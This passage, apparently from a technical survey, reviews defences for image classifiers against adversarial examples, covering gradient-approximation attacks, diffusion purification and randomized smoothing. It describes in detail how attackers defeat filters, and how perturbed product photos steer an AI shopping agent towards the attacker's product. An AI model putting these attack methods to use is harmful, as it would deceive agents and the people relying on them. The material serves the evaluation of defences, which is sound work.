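$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{E}_t\,F(t(x))=\mathrm{E}_t\,\nabla_x F(t(x))\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x F(t_j(x))$$

The resulting change works against most draws, including ones the attacker has never seen. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that an attacker needs neither tool for steps such as cropping and rescaling. These are ordinary differentiable operations, so the attacker can treat them as extra layers of the network.

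Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a 2018 conference, whose designers all claimed they would withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one partially.

Several of the defences were denoisers or similar filters. One team had tried JPEG compression, rounding pixel values, and two more elaborate methods, one that drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly and another that rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. The best of these had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, but BPDA and EOT reduced it to zero. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had considered an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards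 more probable ones, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%. Adversarial training, which involves no pre-processing, kept 47% accuracy under the same perturbation limit, and adding PixelDefend did not improve it further.

Some signs of an obfuscated gradient can be found without designing a new attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, the gradient is probably misleading. It is probably also misleading if an attack that can change an image without limit still fails on some images, since it could have replaced the whole picture.

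### Pixel deflection and the competition winner

Athalye and Carlini (2018) next attacked two denoising defences in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes one of them, which replaces pixels mostly outside the regions that matter for recognition. The replacement step has no usable gradient, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA. With changes of at most 4 levels out of 255, they cut accuracy on ImageNet to zero. When they chose the wrong label in advance, they obtained it 97% of the time, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the random defence gave that label in nine runs out of ten.

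The other defense was the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, described by Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They noticed that small errors left by an ordinary denoiser grow as they pass through the classifier's layers, so they trained theirs to make the classifier respond to the denoised image as it would to the clean one, instead of training it to match the clean image's pixels. This denoiser is a neural network with no random steps, so attacking it required no special technique. Ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero within the same budget, and every targeted attack succeeded.

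Liao and colleagues had claimed security only against attackers unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini reply that such security is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined this kind of attacker as extremely weak, to show that some defences failed even against it, and many older defences already withstood it. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. This seems right for any published or widely used filter, though it remains unclear how much not knowing which filter is used weakens the attack.

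### Random pre-processing

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most published random filters do not even increase the computation an attack needs. They repeated earlier attacks on five random defences using only one random draw per step, which switches EOT off. Success rates stayed between 96% and 100%. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradient calculations were enough, whereas the original attack had used 30,000.

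An attack with many small steps gets a new random draw at each one, so it averages over the randomness even with one draw per step. Gao and colleagues rotated images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The attack fooled the classifier on every image, both with fifty steps of one draw each and with ten steps of five draws each.

EOT becomes useful when the randomness is strong. With Gaussian noise of sigma 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, 100 steps with ten draws each reached the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. But noise that strong makes the classifier less accurate, so the defender has to retrain it on noisy images. Gao and colleagues proved in a simple model that this retraining removes the protection the noise gave.

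In their model, the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. The table applies their formulas with a standard deviation of 1 for the added number and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

| System | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive the attack | Correct under attack |
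|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure protection by the middle column, which counts only inputs that the system got right before the attack. By that measure, the random shift helps until retraining and voting restore the original accuracy, when the benefit disappears. The last column gives the share of all inputs that the system gets right under attack. That share is lower with the random shift than without it, and returns to its starting value only after retraining and voting.

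Real networks behaved similarly. On ten ImageNet classes, Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations in sequence. Training the classifier on transformed pictures brought its accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate close to 100%.

Randomness also helps an attacker who can keep trying. If an altered image gets past a random filter one time in ten, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, and testing a version without it if a designer insists on using it.

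Newer results for noise combined with a filter are more favourable. *DIGN* (2026) adds noise and up to 50 passes of a bilateral filter to networks already trained for robustness. Stalder and colleagues did much the same, but with fewer safeguards against weak averaging. The attacks in *DIGN* use the exact gradient through the filter. As the attacker went from 5 to 30 noise draws per step, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.7% without filtering but only from 80.5% to 79.7% with it, and the filtered accuracy hardly changed after 10 draws.

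That is better evidence than a static test, and it suggests that more averaging alone would not break the defence. A different kind of attack could still do better, because a calculation as long as 50 consecutive filter passes can make the gradient unreliable. In a related set-up, accuracy was 72.5% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, compared with 75.9% under PGD.

### Where the substitute gradient fails

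The simplest form of BPDA depends on the denoiser's output staying close to its input. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes pre-processing that deliberately breaks this condition while keeping the picture recognisable to the classifier.

Diffusion models, the subject of the next section, seem to break the assumption that a filter barely changes its input, though they weren't designed to. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared the input and output of several denoisers on clean images. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression changed the images little, while diffusion models made stronger, structured changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that treating a diffusion model as if it did nothing gives the attacker the wrong gradient. The table gives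 the percentage of ImageNet-type pictures misclassified after changes of up to 4 levels out of 255.

| Pre-processing | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | Attack with this filter's own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter, 5×5 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 54.2 | no gradient |
| DiffPure (a diffusion model) | 6.0 | 15.8 | not tried |

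The filters themselves caused some of the errors in the first column. The mean filter caused errors on 13% of the pictures even without an attack.

The BPDA column is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. Wang and colleagues computed those attacks through one fast diffusion model and then tried the same images on every denoiser, so the column also reflects how well the images transferred. Another diffusion-based method, SSNI, fared much worse than DiffPure, with 64.0% of images misclassified. Replacing the substitute gradient with the fast model's real one is a more direct test. This raised the success rate against DiffPure from 15.8% to 63.6%, while the rate against the mean filter rose much less, from 77.6% to 94.2%. The substitute had therefore made the attack on DiffPure much weaker, even though it had worked well enough against the simple filters.

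### When the attacker does not know the filter

An attacker on a commercial service usually sees only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that needs only this label. It starts from a heavily altered image that the system already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, querying the system to check that the label stays wrong. The paper describes such attacks as more robust to simple defences than attacks that need gradients or scores.

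Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that decision-based attacks are surprisingly sensitive to pre-processing. Ordinary steps such as resizing made the changes needed to fool the classifier up to seven times as large. More queries did not help, because progress levelled off after about 10,000. The table gives the average L2 change for one attack on an ImageNet network, first without and then with knowledge of the pre-processing.

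| Pre-processing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

The unaware attacker wastes effort on changes that never reach the classifier, because the shrinking step in the table keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. An attack that spreads its change over all the pixels needs √21, or about 4.6, times the length to have the same effect on the remaining pixels. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.57, the exact ratio of the widths, gives 16.5, the value Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

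An attacker who knows the pre-processing step can avoid this waste. For shrinking, they attack a picture at the smaller size, then compute the smallest change to the large picture that makes it shrink to the attacked one. For rounding and JPEG compression, they steer the trial steps towards changes that survive the processing. When the attacker had this knowledge, rounding and JPEG compression made the system easier to fool than it was with no pre-processing, as the 5×5 median had in He and colleagues' tests.

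The SwinIR result is the most encouraging for denoising, because even the informed attacker had to change the image almost three times as much as without SwinIR. But the attack method works best when applying the pre-processing a second time changes nothing, which is not true of SwinIR, so a better attack may exist.

Attackers can also identify the pre-processing. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any disturbance to such a pair changes one of the labels. They then guess a pre-processing step and alter both images in ways that would leave that step's output unchanged. The labels cannot change if the guess is right, but one of them probably will if it is wrong, so repeated trials show whether the guess is correct.

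On models hosted by Hugging Face, this method identified a common resizing step in about 49 queries, a JPEG quality setting in 70 and an arbitrary resizing step in 632. The attacker needs to make these queries only once and can then attack any number of pictures. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that query attacks that account for the resizing step defeat most defences built to protect it.

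The method can only confirm a step that the attacker has guessed. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, whose possible settings are easy to list, but not on denoisers. A private neural denoiser would be much harder to guess, and random noise makes it harder to tell whether a label changed because of the guess. Gao and colleagues accept that random pre-processing hinders an attacker who knows little about it and can make only a few queries.

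For simple filters, though, the attacker may not need to identify the exact filter. Wang and colleagues computed attack images through a mean filter, then tested them on systems with other defenses that they had not queried. The images fooled the classifier every time behind a Gaussian filter, but only 35.8% of the time behind JPEG compression and 7.4% behind DiffPure.

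## Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models are the neural networks behind most AI image generators. They start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture remains. The same network can clean a noisy photograph. Diffusion purification puts such a model in front of a classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the input and then removes it, aiming to remove any adversarial perturbation as well. Attacks that easily defeat simple filters are much less effective against diffusion models.

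### How the model estimates a clean picture

During training, a program takes a clean picture x, adds Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ, and adjusts the network D to minimise the squared error

$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert D(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\sigma)-x\rVert_2^2,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

over many pictures and noise levels. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy picture y, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and noise with σ = 0.3 has given it the value 0.7. White is then about nine times as likely as black, so the best estimate is 0.90. With σ = 1, the same value reveals little, and the best estimate is a grey of 0.55.

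Tweedie's formula relates this estimate to the distribution of images:

$$\hat x=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla_y\log p_\sigma(y)$$

Here p_σ(y) is the probability density of noisy pictures. It is an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible clean picture. The gradient of a bell curve centred on x is the curve itself multiplied by (x − y)/σ². Averaging over all clean pictures and dividing by p_σ(y) therefore gives

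$$\nabla_y\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{\mathrm{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}$$

and rearranging gives the formula. The gradient points towards more probable pictures, so a network that has learned only to remove noise can also tell a program how to make a picture more like the ones it trained on.

At high noise levels a single estimate is a blurred average, so a diffusion model works in small steps. Going from σ = 0.3 to σ = 0.2 moves the picture a third of the way to the current estimate, and the network then makes a new estimate from the result. The pixel in the example moves from 0.70 to 0.77, and its new estimate is above 0.99.

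### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed the method that most later work builds on, DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. Choose a time t* between 0 and 1, which sets the amount of noise, and mix the possibly attacked picture x_a with Gaussian noise ε.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing noise and adding a little fresh noise at each step.
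3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The mixture in the first step is

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon$$

where α falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1. With α = 0.9, the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

The diffusion model trains without attacked images or the classifier, so the same purifier can protect any existing classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself and often fails against kinds of attack that it did not include.

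Nie and colleagues proved that the distribution of attacked pictures moves steadily closer to that of clean ones as the noise grows, and they concluded that the noise washes out the perturbation. But the theorem does not establish how close the two distributions get at a practical noise level. Suppose an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels out of 255, and the purifier adds noise with σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. For each value, the noise is typically about eight times as large as the attack. But across the whole picture, the perturbation has a length of 1.74, while the noise along the perturbation's direction is typically only 0.25. Noise of this strength does not hide the attack, so purification works only if the denoiser fails to reproduce the perturbation.

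A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that increase with t*. This bound is lowest when t* is zero and the purifier does nothing. The theorem therefore describes the damage that noise can do, but it does not show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

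### Choosing the amount of noise

The added noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of too much noise with images reduced to a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Suppose the model returns every noisy value to the nearer of the two. At σ = 0.5, noise pushes 2.3% of the values across zero, and the model turns them into clean examples of the wrong class. This share rises to 16% at σ = 1 and 31% at σ = 2.

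*DiffAttack* (2023) found that on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean pictures fell as the diffusion time increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at a moderate time. Short diffusion times also made gradients easier for the attacker to compute.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on web pages that an AI agent reads as pictures. The agent has to choose the correct product from five in a shop, and the attacker has altered the photo of one of the others. The attacker knows the agent's model but not the purifier.

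| Noise level (t*) | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy on attacked pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

With only 60 attacked pages, the decline at the highest level could be due to chance, but the increase up to 0.2 is far too large to be. The perturbations in this test were eight times as strong as the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and weaker attacks should need less noise.

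Some purifiers estimate how much noise to add to each picture. SSNI, one such purifier, kept 56.7% accuracy on the attacked pages, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when Lin and colleagues added a smooth perturbation, because the estimator treated it as ordinary picture content.

### How the first results fell

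A white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recompute the intermediate images instead of storing them. For changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, they reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% against the AutoAttack battery. They also reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how later tests found that these gains were overestimated.

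Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, re-examined the method. The adjoint method gives only approximate gradients, which can make a purifier look stronger than it is. They instead computed gradients through a version of the denoising process with fewer, longer steps, and averaged over random draws (EOT). Nguyen and colleagues list the resulting accuracies beside their own for the same CIFAR-10 network, again for changes of up to 8 levels:

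| Defence | No attack (%) | PGD with EOT (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best of three | 87.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 46.8 | 63.1 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| NADD | 90.2 | 59.5 | 71.1 |

Of the two attacks, AutoAttack is the stronger against the adversarially trained network but much the weaker against all three purifiers. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure in each row is the relevant one. On those figures, the adversarially trained network beats every purifier in the table, and DiffPure, which originally led it, now trails by almost 17 points. DiffPure appeared to keep 81.5% accuracy under BPDA, an attack poorly suited to diffusion models.

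*ADBM* (2024) reported lower accuracy under attack for DiffPure than earlier evaluations had. Its comparison lists 71.3% from the original evaluation and 51.1% from Lee and Kim's. Its own attack, which builds on theirs, reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

Lee and Kim's own purifier runs DiffPure eight times with gradually increasing noise. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, and did not design one for the new method. In a small test by Räber and colleagues, with changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy with this purifier was only about 20%.

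### What remains after purification

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the remaining robustness to randomness, although the usual explanation is that the model moves an attacked picture back among natural ones. The purifier takes a different random path on every run, so an attacker cannot easily find a change to the picture that works every time.

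Wang and colleagues mapped how purified pictures respond to small local changes and found that purification seldom restored the original response. More often, it weakened or redirected the perturbation. The web-page tests had similar results for smooth perturbations. In a typical case, 62% of the perturbation's energy remained in the product photo even at a noise level of 0.4. The agent usually chose correctly at that level, so a correct answer does not show that the perturbation is gone.

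Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reject the usual explanation. They prove that an attack computed through the purifier acts mainly on the diffusion model rather than on the classifier. The attack steers the denoising steps so that the model produces pictures the classifier gets wrong. They attribute the high accuracies in earlier work to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each attacked picture only once.

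Purifying a picture only once is a poor test of the defence because the result is random. If a picture fools the system on a quarter of runs, the defence will pass a single-run test three times out of four, but an attacker can resubmit the picture until it gets through. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection and adds that EOT, which averages gradients over random runs, can be a weak attack here because different runs may need different changes to the picture and the average may suit none of them. The DiffHammer attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool.

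DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. It limits them using a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, rather than an L-infinity limit of 8 levels. A denoiser trained on natural pictures is unlikely to remove such a change, which can resemble a shadow or a tint. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (May 2026) ran this attack on two standard purifiers for CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure and a simpler one that denoises in a single step. Accuracy fell to 0% with both.

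The test used only 64 pictures, but none were classified correctly, so the true accuracy is unlikely to be above 5%. This shows that DiffPure is almost useless against smooth changes that may exceed 8 levels, but not how many pictures an attacker could get misclassified within that limit. The 0% is not directly comparable with the 46.8%, because the attacks had different limits on how much they could change a picture.

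### TARO: correcting the picture by optimisation

Wesego and Rooshenas propose a purifier that adjusts the picture repeatedly instead of running the diffusion model backwards once. At each round, the network makes one estimate of the clean picture from a lightly noised copy, u_f, and another from a more heavily noised copy, u_c. The program then moves the picture towards the target

$$u=u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

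The heavily noised estimate should contain less of the attack, while the lightly noised one should contain more of the real detail. If they give a pixel the values 0.40 and 0.50, then γ = 1.5 sets the target at 0.55, above both. On CIFAR-10, under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 levels, accuracy was 74% with γ = 0.5, 87% with γ = 1.5 and 56% with γ = 3.

In the main tests, TARO kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 51.3% for DiffPure. But these attacks approximated the gradient through the whole series of adjustments with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through every adjustment, TARO's accuracy fell to 71.1%. That test used only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way.

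A second version of TARO adds a network trained on adversarial perturbations. It kept 87.5% in the stricter test and 90.1% under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, the latter on the same 64 pictures. These are the best results so far for purification under demanding attacks, but they rest on very few pictures. The extra network also makes the defence depend partly on the attacks in its training data, which weakens one of the original arguments for purification.

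Wesego and Rooshenas show how easily a test of a purifier that works by optimisation can go wrong. Each adjustment follows a gradient, so an attacker has to calculate how that gradient changes with the input. Common software discards this information by default. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored it for CLIPure, an earlier purifier of this kind, the accuracy of its two versions fell from a reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%.

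### NADD: more noise, with a correction

NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure, with a sigma of 16, many times the whole brightness range. That much noise would normally erase the object, so at each early denoising step NADD pulls the picture back towards a target a short random distance from the input. The target is not the input itself because an exact copy would bring the attack back.

The pull toward the input picture has to stop before the last steps. When Nguyen and colleagues let it continue to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping earlier made the system more robust but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures.

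Nguyen and colleagues report a record 44.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4 levels, compared with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 38.7% for DiffPure. The 2-point lead is weak evidence because they tested 512 pictures, so chance alone could shift the result by about 4 points. Räber and colleagues list the two older figures as results under PGD. If that is correct, the comparison is between an AutoAttack score and PGD scores, and on CIFAR-10 purifiers scored 12 to 16 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

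NADD's gain in speed is clearer, as it needs 1.1 seconds per picture on a fast graphics processor, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed around their correction step to future research.

### Purification by realistic compression

Räber and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a neural network for image compression. Such a network discards fine detail and generates plausible new detail when it rebuilds the picture. One model, CRDR, has a setting for how realistic the result looks. The table gives its accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet pictures under attacks that use full gradients and change pixel values by up to 4 levels.

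| Attack | Low realism (%) | High realism (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 9.4 | 23.3 |
| PGD, 400 steps | 7.7 | 19.2 |

Higher realism improves accuracy under attack at every number of steps. Only part of this gain comes from better accuracy on clean pictures. After 400 steps, accuracy under attack was 31% of clean accuracy with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism.

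The comparison with diffusion models is much less secure. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as about as robust as DiffPure and Lee and Kim's purifier, based on 35.9% under a ten-step attack, but their own longer attack almost halved a similar figure. However, CRDR needs only 1.5 seconds to process 100 pictures, whereas Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than an hour on the same type of hardware.

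Using the full gradient does not always make an attack strong. Under such an attack, another compression model appeared to keep 78.8% accuracy, almost as much as without an attack. Replacing its gradient with random numbers made no difference, so the gradient held no useful information. An attack that used the gradient of a network trained to imitate the model reduced its accuracy to 1%. CRDR did not show this problem at the 4-level limit, where the full gradient gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack. Adding CRDR to 11 classifiers already trained for robustness lowered the accuracy of every one.

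### Web pages read by AI agents

Most purifiers shrink a picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was trained on. This does little harm to a photograph of a dog, but it can make text unreadable. When Lin and colleagues asked a vision-language model questions about text in photographs, a purifier that resized its input lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Running the same purifier on overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

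The experiment on shop pages used tiles and allowed the attacker to change one product photo by up to 64 levels out of 255. People could still recognise the products. Without a defence, the perturbations made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The next table compares an attacker unaware of the defence with one who adapts to it.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware (%) | Adaptive attacker (%) |
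|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 16 out of 255 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

DC-4 is a four-step diffusion purifier that adds extra noise where the attention of the agent's model is highest. DC-4+ also adds more noise to the rest of the page. DiffCAP, another purifier, varies the point at which it stops adding noise from page to page. JPEG and plain noise lost most of their benefit once the attacker knew about them. DC-4 and the fixed noise level lost 30 to 34 points but still did far better than JPEG or plain noise, with a similar loss on clean pages. DC-4+ lost only 8 points to the attacker, but it lost 5.3 points on clean pages, compared with 3.0 for DC-4.

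With 60 pages, the uncertainty is about ±12 points for DC-4 and ±10 for DC-4+. DC-4 did about as well when Lin and colleagues removed the feature that targets the extra noise.

Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive results for diffusion as upper limits on accuracy. They tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart on 20 pages. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed noise level, but only from 97.5% to 95% with DC-4. On ten pages, they also raised the perturbation limit to 128 levels, enough to replace half of a photo's contrast with another picture. The agent still chose correctly on about a third of these pages, so the attack may be missing perturbations that would work.

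## Guarantees from adding noise and then denoising

Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while tests with attacks give only an upper limit. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. A denoiser often cleans the copies before classification, but the proof does not depend on how well the denoiser works.

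### The vote and the radius

Let f be any program that labels images, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when the image carries random noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

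$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if the vote shares are all that is known about f.

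Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius, using 1 − p_A for p_B. Otherwise abstain.

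The second batch has to be fresh because reusing the first would overstate how common a label is if it came first partly by luck. If the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the lower bound is 0.989 and the radius shrinks slightly, from 1.163 to 1.145. If the second batch had only 100 copies and the classifier labeled 99 of them "cat", the bound would be 0.911 and the radius 0.67. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, or 3.2σ with 10,000.

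The guarantee also applies to images that may already have been altered. If the certified radius around such an image exceeds the largest change the attacker could have made, the unaltered original would have received the same label.

### Why an attack inside the radius fails

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points around it, and an attack that changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Suppose 99% of the original cloud gets the label "cat". The proof asks how the other 1% could be arranged to do the most harm after the move. The worst arrangement puts every other label on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the cloud moves straight towards it. The share of votes for "cat" then falls to

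$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5, a change of length 1 can at worst reduce the share from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 can at worst reduce it to 50%. An attacker who knows the weights, the denoiser and σ therefore cannot overturn the majority inside the radius by any method of attack. In practice, the program should draw its noise after it receives the image, because an attacker who could predict the draws could tailor the change to those particular copies.

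When p_B is 1 − p_A, the radius equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the distance Ford and colleagues calculated between an image and the nearest error of a linear classifier. Their formula described neural networks only approximately, but this radius holds for every network because the linear classifier is the worst case.

An attack within the certified radius shifts the votes, but the label stays the same because its lead was large enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random noise "drowns out" the small perturbation. This is only loosely true because, as in diffusion purification, little of the noise lies along the direction of the attack. With σ = 0.5, the noise's typical size in that direction is 0.5, less than half the certified radius of 1.16.

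### A denoiser for the defender's own noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier recognises very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier F, which they left unchanged, and used F(D(x)) as the base classifier.

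They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. A wrong label can also have a large radius, so a certificate does not show that the label is correct. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a classifier trained on noisy images.

Salman and colleagues' denoisers did best when trained to preserve the classifier's label as well as the pixels, although the denoised pictures then had strange artefacts. Using other networks as stand-ins for the protected classifier still gave 31%, so the method can work when the classifier is hidden. They also applied the method to commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and certified more images than without a denoiser. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies per image at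 σ = 0.25, so they could not certify a radius above about 0.38 at 99.9% confidence.

The filters that Athalye, Carlini and others broke had a much harder task, because the attacker could adapt to them. Salman and colleagues' denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution is known exactly. If it removes the noise poorly, the vote is closer and the system returns a smaller radius or abstains, but any radius it returns is still valid, apart from the small statistical risk of error. Without the noise and the vote, the same denoiser would be an ordinary filter with no guarantee.

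### One step of a diffusion model

Better denoisers should therefore mean larger certified radii, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, tried a diffusion model and a classifier that were both already available. A diffusion model expects a picture scaled by √α and mixed with noise of variance 1 − α, so they chose the time at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

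The model uses pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, noise of σ = 0.5 becomes σ = 1, which gives α = 0.5. The program multiplies the noisy copy by √0.5, runs the network once and passes its estimate of the clean picture to the classifier.

Running the full series of denoising steps gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy than a single step. Each step adds fresh noise, which destroys more information about the original, and the model then fills in plausible detail that may belong to another class. A single step gives a blurred but mostly faithful picture. The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps, because a sampler that adds none did better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, that sampler raised one classifier's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0% and another's from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

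Diffusion models also benefit from being trained on a wide range of noise levels, as is usual. With σ = 0.5, such a model led to 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.1% for one trained only on that noise level.

The table gives Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The classifier scores 88.6% on ordinary pictures without any added noise.

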